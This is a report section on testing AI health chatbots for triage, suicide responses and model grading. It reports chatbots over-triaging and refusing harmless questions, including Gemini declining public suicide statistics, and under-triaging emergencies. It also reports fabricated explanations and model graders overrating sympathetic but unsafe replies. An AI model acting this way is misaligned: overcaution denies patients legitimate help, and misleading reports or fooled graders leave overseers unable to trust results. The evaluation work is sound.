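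### Why the test must not mention missing facts

Patients don't say when they have left something out, and often don't realise it. If a tester adds "some information may be missing" to the prompt, the model no longer has to detect the gap. An assistant could get full marks on a set of incomplete cases by asking a question whenever that phrase appeared.

Yang and Wu therefore hid everything that could give the answer away. Before a model chose an action, they did not show it what percentage of the facts it had, how many remained or what the remaining facts were about. They showed the list of possible questions only after a model had chosen to ask, because the list would have revealed that more facts existed.

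Even so, the prompt described asking as an available action, which is a hint. *ClinDet-Bench* likewise offered "Unable to determine" as an answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that adding an explicit option to abstain changed models' behaviour far more than altering the medical question did. A model that recognises 55% of undeterminable cases when offered the option may recognise fewer in an ordinary conversation.

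The wording of an abstention option can also affect how often a model chooses it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct answer in multiple-choice questions based on difficult real cases with an abstention option. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time, although the questions and wrong answers were the same in all three versions. A result from only one version would therefore reflect the option's wording as much as the model's behavior.

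A general instruction to ask before advising is acceptable in a test prompt if the product will have the same instruction in use. Hua, Ayubcha and their co-authors wrote one that contained no facts about any of their cases, and a health service could adopt it unchanged. The test is misleading when the prompt contains information the product won't have, such as a warning attached only to the incomplete cases.

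Testers should also mix complete, determinable and undeterminable messages in random order, without labels. An assistant that always asks for clarification will then fail on the complete and determinable messages, and one that never asks will fail on the undeterminable ones.

### Whether to reward caution

A test could count every question or referral as safe and penalise only wrong advice. The argument for this is that false reassurance can kill a patient, which is far worse than an afternoon wasted on a needless appointment. Models also tend to answer too soon, as the assumed values in *ClinDet-Bench* show, so a scoring rule that favours caution would push developers to correct this.

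But an assistant that referred everyone would get a perfect score under such a rule. Needless referrals can harm other patients by crowding emergency departments, which research cited in *CARE-Bench* links to delayed care and worse outcomes. Asking questions can delay urgent treatment, and patients who hear too many warnings may start to ignore them.

Current chatbots both underestimate and overestimate urgency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots told the patient to wait 24 to 48 hours in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%). In less urgent cases, they often recommended faster care than the patient needed. All the messages were complete, so missing facts can't explain the errors.

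Asking clarifying questions can reduce both missed dangers and needless restrictions, or reduce one while increasing the other. Abbasian and colleagues also had models judge whether foods were safe for a patient with an undisclosed condition; 186 of the foods were unsafe and 301 were safe. After clarifying questions, Claude Opus 4.8 missed six unsafe foods instead of 42 and needlessly forbade 34 safe ones instead of 49. Gemini 3.1 Pro forbade 21 safe foods instead of 46 but missed 26 unsafe ones instead of five, which would be a worse result for a patient with a dangerous allergy.

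Whether caution is worthwhile therefore depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose 1,000 people write to the out-of-hours assistant that their leg is sore and they may have pulled a muscle. Twenty of them have a blood clot and need same-day care. If the assistant first asks about swelling and recent travel, 100 people, including two with clots, never reply. Among those who reply, it misses one more clot and sends 100 people without clots to a doctor.

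| Policy | Clots missed | Needless same-day visits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend self-care to everyone | 20 | 0 |
| Recommend same-day care to everyone | 0 | 980 |
| Ask first, then advise | 3 | 100 |

If one missed clot is as bad as *m* needless visits, the total harm from the three policies is equivalent to 20*m*, 980 and 3*m* + 100 needless visits. Asking first is best when *m* is between about 6 and 293. Someone who thinks a missed clot is 500 times as bad as a needless visit should send everyone to a doctor, provided the doctors can cope with 980 extra patients. Choosing *m* is a judgement about harm and resources, and the health service should make it before testing.

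*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that compares a model with a reference policy for when to ask, what to ask and when to stop. The model's regret is the value it loses relative to that policy, so both useless questions and premature answers lower its score. The score is only as good as the reference policy, and for medicine, doctors would have to agree on one.

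People seem willing to answer a few questions before a model answers theirs. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, studied 163 people who asked language models their own health questions. The participants valued requests for context even when these delayed the answer by several turns. But they had agreed to take part in a study, and a patient in pain may give up sooner.

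In the sore leg example, the two patients with clots who never reply account for most of the missed cases. The assistant could reach some of them by adding one sentence before its questions that tells anyone who is also short of breath or has chest pain to call an ambulance.

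## High-risk scenarios

The out-of-hours assistant can under-triage, advising less urgent care than the patient needs, or over-triage, advising more. A missed blood clot does far more harm than a needless appointment, so testers include a higher proportion of dangerous cases in a scenario set than patients' messages would contain. Because of this difference, they have to interpret the results carefully.

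### Severity and probability

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For the assistant, the probability of harm depends on how often a certain kind of message arrives, how often the assistant mishandles it, and how often the mistake harms the patient.

Suppose ten of the 10,000 messages the service receives each month come from people having heart attacks. If the assistant under-triages 5% of them, and the delay seriously harms half of those patients, the expected number of harmed patients is 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 a month, or three a year. If another 1,000 messages are about sore throats, and the assistant needlessly sends 30% of these patients to a doctor, it wastes 300 appointments a month. Comparing the two risks requires judging how many wasted appointments are as bad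 as one untreated heart attack, which is the same kind of judgement as in the sore leg example.

Scenario testing can supply only the 5% and 30% figures. The number of messages has to come from usage records, and the chance that a delay causes harm has to come from clinical research.

Testers also need to distinguish between severity, rarity and difficulty. A scenario is severe if a mistake could do great harm, rare if few patients send such a message, and hard if the system often gets it wrong. A stroke is severe, but it may be easy for a model to recognize because its signs are well known. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, the chatbots correctly triaged 94.4% of emergencies but only 19.6% of cases that needed an assessment within a week. Selecting the cases that the chatbots most often got wrong would therefore have produced a test set with few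 emergencies.

### From a weighted test set to a rate in use

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on 150 patient questions about breathing and lung problems. The set had 50 low-risk, 50 moderate-risk and 50 high-risk questions, and all the high-risk ones called for immediate emergency care. Lung specialists judged whether each reply was clinically acceptable, meaning accurate, safe and urgent enough.

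The researchers call the set a stress test and say it doesn't represent the questions patients ask. To estimate performance in use, a tester can multiply the result for each risk level by that level's share of real questions and add up the products. The last row of the table assumes that 90% of real questions are low-risk, 9% moderate-risk and 1% high-risk.

| Acceptable replies | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
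|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk questions | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| Moderate-risk questions | 90% | 84% | 76% |
| High-risk questions | 78% | 68% | 58% |
| Whole test set | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Reweighted by assumed frequency | 95.3% | 91.0% | 86.6% |

ChatGPT-5.5's failure rate falls from 12% in the test set to 4.7% after reweighting. In 10,000 real questions, it would give 472 unacceptable replies: 360 to low-risk questions, 90 to moderate-risk questions and 22 to high-risk questions. If the service considers a moderate-risk failure ten times as bad as a low-risk one, and a high-risk failure 1,000 times as bad, the 22 high-risk failures account for 95% of the total harm. However, they lower the reweighted score, which is 95.3%, by only about 0.2 percentage points.

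Testers should report results separately for each risk level and show any weights for frequency or severity, so that readers can substitute their own. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of the 50 high-risk questions (8%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 19%, and reweighting does not narrow that interval.

### The ChatGPT Health study

The best-known test of high-risk scenarios is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in February. It tested ChatGPT Health within days of OpenAI's consumer launch of the product on 7 January 2026.

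Researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. Each of the 60 vignettes appeared in 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race (two options), sex (two options), whether there was an anchoring remark (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious), and whether there was a barrier to care (such as poor insurance). This produced 960 responses.

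Three physicians set the correct urgency using clinical guidelines. Half the vignettes were clear cases with one right answer, and half were edge cases in which either of two neighbouring levels was acceptable. The clear cases gave these results:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
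| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The last row attracted the most attention. But its 64 responses came from only four vignettes, which described two patients. One had a worsening asthma attack, and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues shows how unevenly the errors fell:

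| Emergency | Under-triage with clinical findings | Under-triage with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 88% of its asthma responses and 16% of its ketoacidosis responses, so the 52% average is not representative of either condition. The researchers added the four textbook emergencies after a referee asked about the small number of emergencies. Including them would reduce the overall under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. They ran these cases on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and OpenAI may have updated the product in between.

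ChatGPT Health's replies to the asthma case suggested why the errors occurred. They mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but can fail when the danger lies in how an illness is likely to progress.

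A study of ChatGPT Health ran each condition only once, in a new conversation. In the ketoacidosis vignette with laboratory results, the system under-triaged white patients in one of eight responses and Black patients in four of eight. This difference could be due to chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur 28% of the time if five errors fell at random among 16 responses. Across the whole study, race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect, although the researchers could not rule out differences large enough to matter.

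One referee also concluded from these weak effects that the researchers hadn't really tested the system 960 times. If the variations hardly change the output, the 16 conditions are more like repeated runs of one case. They show that the asthma error was persistent, but provide little evidence about how many other emergencies ChatGPT Health would miss.

### The anchoring result

Anchoring remarks significantly increased the odds of a shift in the recommended urgency, with an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two conditions, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The recommended urgency shifted in 8 of 240 edge-case responses without an anchoring remark (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%).

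These remarks therefore made a shift four times as likely. The odds ratio calculated directly from the four counts is about 4.5. The published figure of 11.7 is also an odds ratio, but it comes from a statistical model that gives each vignette its own baseline, which tends to produce a larger ratio.

The abstract describes family or friends who minimised the symptoms, but according to the methods, some of the remarks raised a false alarm instead. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed an anchoring remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. In the clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours, under-triage was slightly lower with the remarks (13.4%) than without them (17.9%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

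### Whether the answer format caused the errors

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not try other prompts. They acknowledged that an open conversation might have produced more hedged advice.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated the effect of format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their first experiment, they wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of the letter runs and all 25 of the free-answer runs. Two Claude models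 were right every time in both formats. Forbidding clarifying questions did not by itself have a comparably large effect.

An early version of the paper concluded that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. A later run of the original 60 vignettes on six models, twice per case in most formats, reversed the pattern. The table shows under-triage for the four emergency vignettes.

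| Patient's message | Form of answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with the original rules | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Letter only | 20.8% |

Much of this difference may come from how the graders scored advice to be seen the same day, although the study can't fully separate the effect of scoring from changes in what the models recommended. Every free-text reply to the rewritten messages that was graded as under-triage gave this advice, and many also said when to go straight to the emergency department. The four-level scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", so the graders put same-day advice in the less urgent category. A scale with a same-day level, like the out-of-hours assistant's, would have distinguished it from advice to wait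 two days.

Structured prompts also had opposite effects on two smaller models in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga et al., 2026), reducing DeepSeek-R1 7B's triage performance by 20.5% and improving Mistral 7B's by 15.4%. ChatGPT Health was the most accurate system tested, at 84.6%, but 69.2% of its explanations contained substantial fabrication.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues now accept that the rerun doesn't prove the format caused ChatGPT Health's errors. It also doesn't show what effect follow-up questions would have had. In free text, 60% of replies made the need for emergency care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% included a direct question, but no patient answered. The researchers propose a test with scripted answers, so that a model can ask for a glucose reading and receive it before giving its final advice.

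A physician on their team also disputed the correct answer for the asthma case, because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay such a case. If a doctor's visit within 48 hours were acceptable for the asthma patient, only the ketoacidosis responses would still involve a clear emergency, and ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate would fall from 52% to 16%. One physician's objection isn't enough to overturn the judgement of three who worked from guidelines, but the headline figure depends so heavily on this one label that more doctors should check it.

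### OpenEvidence on the same vignettes

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, which is intended for doctors. Two of the researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study.

| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| Home-care cases over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |
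| Odds ratio for anchoring remarks | 11.7 | 1.08 (no significant effect) |
| Responses without a triage level | 0 of 960 | 65 of 960 |

OpenEvidence missed eight emergencies, all when it received symptoms without clinical findings. ChatGPT Health, by contrast, did slightly worse on emergencies when it had those findings.

The comparison also shows that systems with similar overall accuracy can miss very different numbers of emergencies. OpenEvidence was right in 71.3% of the 449 clear-case responses that gave a recommendation. Counting the 31 clear cases in which it declined to choose as errors lowers its accuracy to about 67%, close to ChatGPT Health's 66%. But OpenEvidence missed eight emergencies, while ChatGPT Health missed 33.

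Jia and colleagues treat refusals as a separate category. All of them occurred in less urgent cases described only by symptoms. In these cases a doctor could often supply the missing findings, but a patient at home usually could not. The lower under-triage rate is encouraging, but it is based on the same two emergencies, and the study can't separate the effects of the model, the product's instructions and its reference sources.

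### How over-triage changes the result

Both products sent about two-thirds of home-care cases to some form of medical care. ChatGPT Health sent none of these patients to an emergency department and mostly recommended a scheduled visit. But it over-triaged 95.3% of home-care cases when it received only symptoms, compared with 34.4% when it also had clinical findings. The 95.3% rate is probably closer to what patients at home would experience.

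One referee objected that emergencies are unlikely to be the main use of such a product, because people who are seriously ill tend to call an ambulance. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that some will ask the chatbot anyway, and that rare errors matter at a large scale. According to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Mount Sinai's announcement of the study, OpenAI reported about 40 million daily users. If one in 10,000 of them described an emergency, that would be 4,000 people a day.

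Reweighting the results by how common each kind of message is partly supports both sides. If 70% of messages needed only home care, 20% a visit within weeks, 9% a visit within 48 hours and 1% an emergency department, ChatGPT Health's accuracy on clear cases would fall from 66% to 51%, because it makes its most common error on messages that need only home care. Of 10,000 replies, about 4,750 would be too urgent and 190 too mild, including 52 missed emergencies. A health service would have to plan for both the missed emergencies and thousands of extra visits.

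Catching emergencies may require some over-triage. In the psychiatric triage study, 763 of the chatbots' 786 errors were ratings that were too urgent, and chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The chatbots mostly agreed on which cases were more urgent, and differed mainly in their thresholds between triage levels.

The researchers worked out a rule for each chatbot to correct its recommendations. The rules improved accuracy on reworded messages about the same cases without causing more missed emergencies. This suggests that developers can remove some over-triage without making the chatbots less safe, although nobody has yet tested the rules on new cases.

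### Responses to people at risk of suicide

In ordinary triage, the main danger is that a chatbot will tell someone who needs urgent care to wait. When a person is at risk of suicide, a chatbot can also do harm by giving them dangerous information, or by refusing to talk and not telling them where to get help.

McBain and colleagues (2025) tested the first of these dangers in a study in *Psychiatric Services*. They wrote 30 questions related to suicide, and 13 psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated how likely a direct answer to each was to help someone harm themselves. The researchers then asked 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 runs. In the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, McBain called it reassuring that none of the three ever answered the highest-risk questions.

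The chatbots' responses varied more for questions between the lowest and highest risk levels. According to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries*, ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions slightly more often (78%) than low-risk ones (73%). Gemini rarely answered any question about suicide, including requests for public statistics. A test that counted only refusals would have ranked Gemini safest, but McBain argues that a chatbot should respond to a person in distress with sympathy and a helpline number rather than an error message.

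ChatGPT Health has a separate safeguard for suicidal thoughts, a banner that links to the American crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios involving such thoughts, each written in two versions, and ran each version under 16 conditions. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms, and in none when the message also included normal test results.

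The researchers describe the banner as inverted because it appeared more often for patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method (23 of 96 responses) than for those who had thought of a method (16 of 96). All 23 appearances came from one scenario and all 16 from another, which is too little evidence to establish a general pattern. The banner was still clearly unreliable, and a tester who examined only the model's text would have missed the problem.

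Many benchmarks test only the model. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) collected 20,000 responses from five models, with 2,000 from each model on suicide and 2,000 on self-harm. To make the comparison fair, it tested the model used in Ash, a mental health app, without the app's risk classifier, crisis banner or other protections. The results therefore compare models, and a health service would still have to test the complete product.

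Newer tests also assess what a chatbot does to help. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes 90 conversations with simulated users who represented four levels of suicide risk and varied in how openly they discussed it. One level was no risk, which lets testers detect false alarms as well as missed risks.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 718 crisis conversations, three times each. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and set criteria for a good reply, such as recognising the crisis, calming the person and pointing to suitable help. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%.

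The models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on harmful content, but 46.0% of those on de-escalation. Even when a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one required step towards help in 35.3% of conversations. Most of these replies still offered some route to human support, but in 5.5% of these conversations the model never offered any. Scores were lower in conversations with several turns (68.5%) than in single exchanges (74.2%).

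DistressBench's weights run from 1 to 20, but they compare criteria only within a single conversation. A 20 in a conversation about vague low mood doesn't mean the same as a 20 in one about immediate danger. The average score therefore doesn't measure severity-weighted risk. To measure that, a service would have to rate the conversations against each other.

### Whether one failure should disqualify a system

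A system can score well on average and still occasionally give a reply that could kill, so some failures seem to call for an absolute limit. McBain proposes that chatbots should never answer questions in the highest risk category, and that medical bodies or legislators should endorse the limits. The three chatbots in his study met this standard in every run, so it is achievable at least for a short list of questions.

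A rule that allows no severe failures is harder to apply to triage. In the respiratory study, Xiao and colleagues defined severe under-triage as advice two or more levels too mild, or advice to delay when the patient needed emergency care. Among the 50 high-risk questions, it occurred once with ChatGPT-5.5, three times with Gemini 3.5 Flash and five times with Grok 4.1. Such a rule would reject all three models despite the difference in their failure counts.

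The verdict could also depend on luck. When all 150 questions were repeated, the urgency changed drastically for two, five and eight questions respectively. A strict rule that allows no failures also favours developers who test less. If a system fails a scenario in 5% of runs, it has a 95% chance of passing one run but only a 36% chance of passing all 20 runs. The rule therefore has to fix the number of runs in advance.

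Disputed labels are another reason for caution, because it would be hard to justify disqualifying a product over the asthma case while physicians disagree about the right answer. A health service could reserve disqualification for replies that every doctor on its panel considers indefensible, such as telling the man with the tight chest to stay at home. Less clear-cut failures would still count towards the under-triage rate.

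The service can't rely on a system's stated confidence to catch the worst errors. In the psychiatric study, the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of the emergencies they under-triaged. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong.

Nurses on telephone lines also miss emergencies, and rejecting an imperfect assistant could leave patients with no advice at night, so there is good reason to compare the assistant's error rate with that of the existing service. The case for releasing a version with a known, repeatable and potentially fatal error is weaker, because the developer can usually try to correct the error first.

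If a version of the assistant is disqualified for failing an emergency scenario, the disqualification should apply only to that version, not permanently to the product. After a repair, testers have to rerun the mild cases as well as the scenario the assistant failed. The easiest repair is to make the assistant more cautious about everything, so the service also needs a limit on over-triage, which means directing patients to more urgent care than they need.

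## Automated graders and simulated patients

Rerunning the mild cases along with the emergencies after every repair soon produces more conversations than doctors can read. In the MATRIX experiments, a clinician needed about five minutes to judge one dialogue, so judging all 2,100 dialogues in the largest experiment would have taken about 175 hours. Someone also has to answer the assistant's questions during each conversation. Testers therefore use one language model to play the patient (a simulated patient) and another to judge the transcript (a model grader).

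Garcia and Badano described such automated evaluation as a scalable addition to human judgement, but burdensome to validate and still in need of human oversight. The simulated patient and the grader may themselves be non-deterministic, so if a result changes between two test sessions, the cause may be either of them or the assistant.

### The MATRIX grader test

A model grader receives a transcript and written criteria, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. Lim and colleagues based their criteria on the expected behaviours and hazards in their scenario library, and the grader returned a verdict of pass or fail. They developed the grader's instructions on two clinical cases that they excluded from the test.

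For the test, they generated one safe dialogue for each of the 80 pairings of specialty and patient input type. OpenAI's model o1 then rewrote each dialogue twice to introduce hazardous behaviour, which added 160 dialogues. Ten clinicians judged 24 dialogues each, and six models judged all 240 five times.

| Grader | Sensitivity (hazardous dialogues flagged) | Specificity (safe dialogues passed) |
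|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.999 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro missed one hazard in 800 judgements and raised about 13 false alarms in each pass through the 80 safe dialogues. The clinicians raised about as many false alarms but missed eight of the 160 hazards.

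The comparison with clinicians is weaker than it looks. Each clinician judged a single specialty, and no other person judged the same dialogues. Clinicians made no mistakes in four of the ten specialties. Gemini's advantage was statistically significant only in pre-operative assessment, where it was compared with one clinician.

The hazards may also have been easy to spot. A dialogue counted as hazardous if the researchers had told o1 to make it hazardous, and deliberate mistakes may be more obvious than accidental ones. Even catching all 160 hazardous dialogues would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.9%, by the rule of three.

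### What an alarm means when hazards are rare

Two thirds of the test dialogues were hazardous, and 93% of Gemini's alarms were correct. If only 1% of dialogues were hazardous, or 100 out of 10,000, Gemini would flag nearly all of the hazardous ones but also 16% of the 9,900 safe ones, or 1,584. Only about 6% of its alarms would then be correct.

The same calculation for two other graders shows the trade-off. The last column assumes that a clinician spends five minutes on each alarm.

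| Grader | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | True share of alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 1,584 | 6% | 140 hours |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 8 | 693 | 12% | 65 hours |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 13 | 396 | 18% | 40 hours |

Reading all 10,000 dialogues would take 833 hours, so even the grader with the most false alarms saves five sixths of that time. It requires 75 more hours of reading than GPT-4.1 and finds eight more hazards, or roughly nine hours for each additional hazard. That extra time is worth spending to find missed heart attacks but not repeated questions.

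The reviewers will make mistakes too. If they are as accurate as the clinicians in the test, they will confirm 95 of the 100 real hazards but also about 253 of the false alarms, so only 27% of the confirmed cases will be real. If a second reviewer must agree, about 90 real hazards and 41 false ones remain, and the share rises to 69%. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, but a dialogue that misleads the grader may well mislead the reviewers in the same way.

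Reviewers also need to check the dialogues that the grader passed. If the grader misses 10% of hazards in practice, rather than 0.1%, there would be ten hazards among roughly 8,300 passed dialogues, and a random sample of 300 would have a 70% chance of containing none. Testers can learn more by adding dialogues with known hazards to the grader's input and counting how many it flags.

### Verdicts that change with the instructions

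A grader's verdict can depend on how testers phrase its instructions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 graders 880 items, mostly from outside medicine. Each item came with two instructions meant to be equivalent, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They sent each instruction twice to measure the grader's ordinary inconsistency and subtract it from the effect of rewording.

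Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when the graders rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. It reduced agreement by 5.7 points when they judged factual accuracy, 4.5 when they chose the better of two replies and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses. After the researchers allowed for this, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded two points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful.

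Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale, since the loss shrank to 7.4 points when the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low. This favours yes-or-no criteria for medical graders, such as "Does the reply advise calling an ambulance?" However, nobody independently checked that both instructions in each pair required the same judgement, so part of the effect may reflect real differences in meaning.

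The surrounding software also affects a grader's consistency. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating to an identical prompt 99.8% of the time when the researchers called it directly, but 68.4% of the time when agent software sent it the items in batches of fifty. Testers should therefore validate a grader in the set-up they will use.

A good grader should respond to changes in a policy's meaning but not its wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this by having graders judge records of AI agents' actions against written safety policies. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction. But rewrites that three annotators had certified as equivalent also changed verdicts, at a rate up to 9.1 percentage points higher than repeating the original policy did. For three of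 the four small graders, the most disruptive rewrite only moved the policy's exceptions to the front. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such excess, so a stronger grader may avoid much of this problem.

Small graders can fail more basic checks. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested a grader with seven billion parameters on 493 criteria from HealthBench. For each criterion, the grader judged one reply written to meet it and another written to violate it. The grader correctly reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of the pairs. Another small model wrote the replies, and some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. The researchers deny that limited model capacity explains the problem, but they tested only one small grader, so they can't rule that out. Testers can easily run the same check on their own grader, for example by giving it a reply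 that tells the man with the tight chest to go to bed.

Tone can mislead stronger graders. In the study by Feier and colleagues, GPT-5 scored the replies and human reviewers checked 760 of them, about a tenth. Most corrections concerned dangerous situations such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. GPT-5 tended to overrate sympathetic replies that left out a necessary safety step. The reviewers deliberately included all high-risk cases in their sample, so the corrections don't show how often GPT-5 was wrong overall.

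### Separating grader error from the assistant's variation

To separate variation in the assistant's replies from variation in the grading, testers can save each reply and grade it more than once. Suppose the assistant gives acceptable advice on the sudden headache in 90% of runs. The grader passes 95% of acceptable replies and 5% of unacceptable ones, and its mistakes are random. Two gradings of the same reply will differ 9.5% of the time, while gradings of two different replies will differ 24.1% of the time. Variation in the assistant's replies accounts for the additional 14.6 percentage points.

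Unless each answer is graded more than once, the grader's mistakes look like inconsistency in the assistant. If the grader wrongly fails 5% of acceptable answers, an assistant that gives acceptable advice in all five runs has only a 77% chance of passing all five (0.95⁵).

Repeat grading can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time. For that, doctors have to label a sample of replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. Testers can then estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity and correct the overall result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978. For hazards, it becomes:

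true hazard rate = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Gemini flags 16.84% of the 10,000 dialogues in the example. The formula gives (0.1684 + 0.84 − 1) ÷ (0.999 + 0.84 − 1) ≈ 1%, which is the correct rate.

This correction works only if the specificity is known precisely. The MATRIX test included 80 safe dialogues, which gives a 95% confidence interval for specificity of about 0.74 to 0.90. If the true specificity were 0.86, the same alarm rate would imply that 3.3% of dialogues were hazardous. At 0.83, the formula would give a negative rate. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point would take about 5,200 labelled safe dialogues, or 430 hours of work, whereas reading every alarm would take 140 hours. Human review is therefore better for rare hazards, and the correction is more useful where failures are common.

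Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the graded replies and the labelled sample. They suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then focusing further labelling on whichever kind of reply, good or bad, adds more uncertainty.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when the correction fails. Its denominator is close to zero when the grader is weak, which magnifies every error in the estimates. The correction can also fail when one labelled sample is reused to compare several systems. On biology exam questions, one grader had a denominator of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's, and a comparison based on a shared sample gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

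The same thing could happen with two versions of the out-of-hours assistant. Suppose an update raises its failure rate from 10% to 12% but also makes its replies more sympathetic, so that the grader catches 70% of failures instead of 90%. If the grader flags 5% of good replies from both versions, the share of all replies it flags falls from 13.5% to 12.8%. Correcting both figures using doctors' labels for the old version's replies gives estimated failure rates of 10% and 9.2%, so the worse version appears better. Doctors therefore need to label replies from each version.

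### Building and checking a simulated patient

A simulated patient follows a script that gives the medical facts, the patient's mood and usually something the patient must do, such as mention a warning symptom or dispute the summary. One script from Lim and colleagues described an anxious, frustrated patient recovering from cataract surgery.

A researcher in human factors, the study of how people interact with systems, first checked whether each candidate model followed its scripts. Llama 3.3 70B always did so at a temperature of 0.1, but only 71% of the time at 0.9. These scores are consistent with 14 conversations per setting, and following the script in all 14 would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. If the simulated patient never mentions the warning symptom, it is unfair to fail the assistant for ignoring it, so testers should confirm that the key facts appear in the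 transcript before they count the verdict.

The same researcher then ranked the realism of the four settings that had perfect scores, and Llama came first in both clinical areas tested. The less realistic patients became aggressive over routine questions or gave stiff, dry answers.

In a workshop, 13 members of the public compared four simulated conversations with transcripts of real consultations, without knowing which was which. In three of the four pairs, most of them thought the simulated one was more realistic. Some expected patients to be brief, while others thought real people ramble. The workshop shows that simulated patients can be convincing, but not that they behave like real patients, because participants' impressions of realism didn't reliably identify the real consultations.

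### Five models in 2,100 conversations

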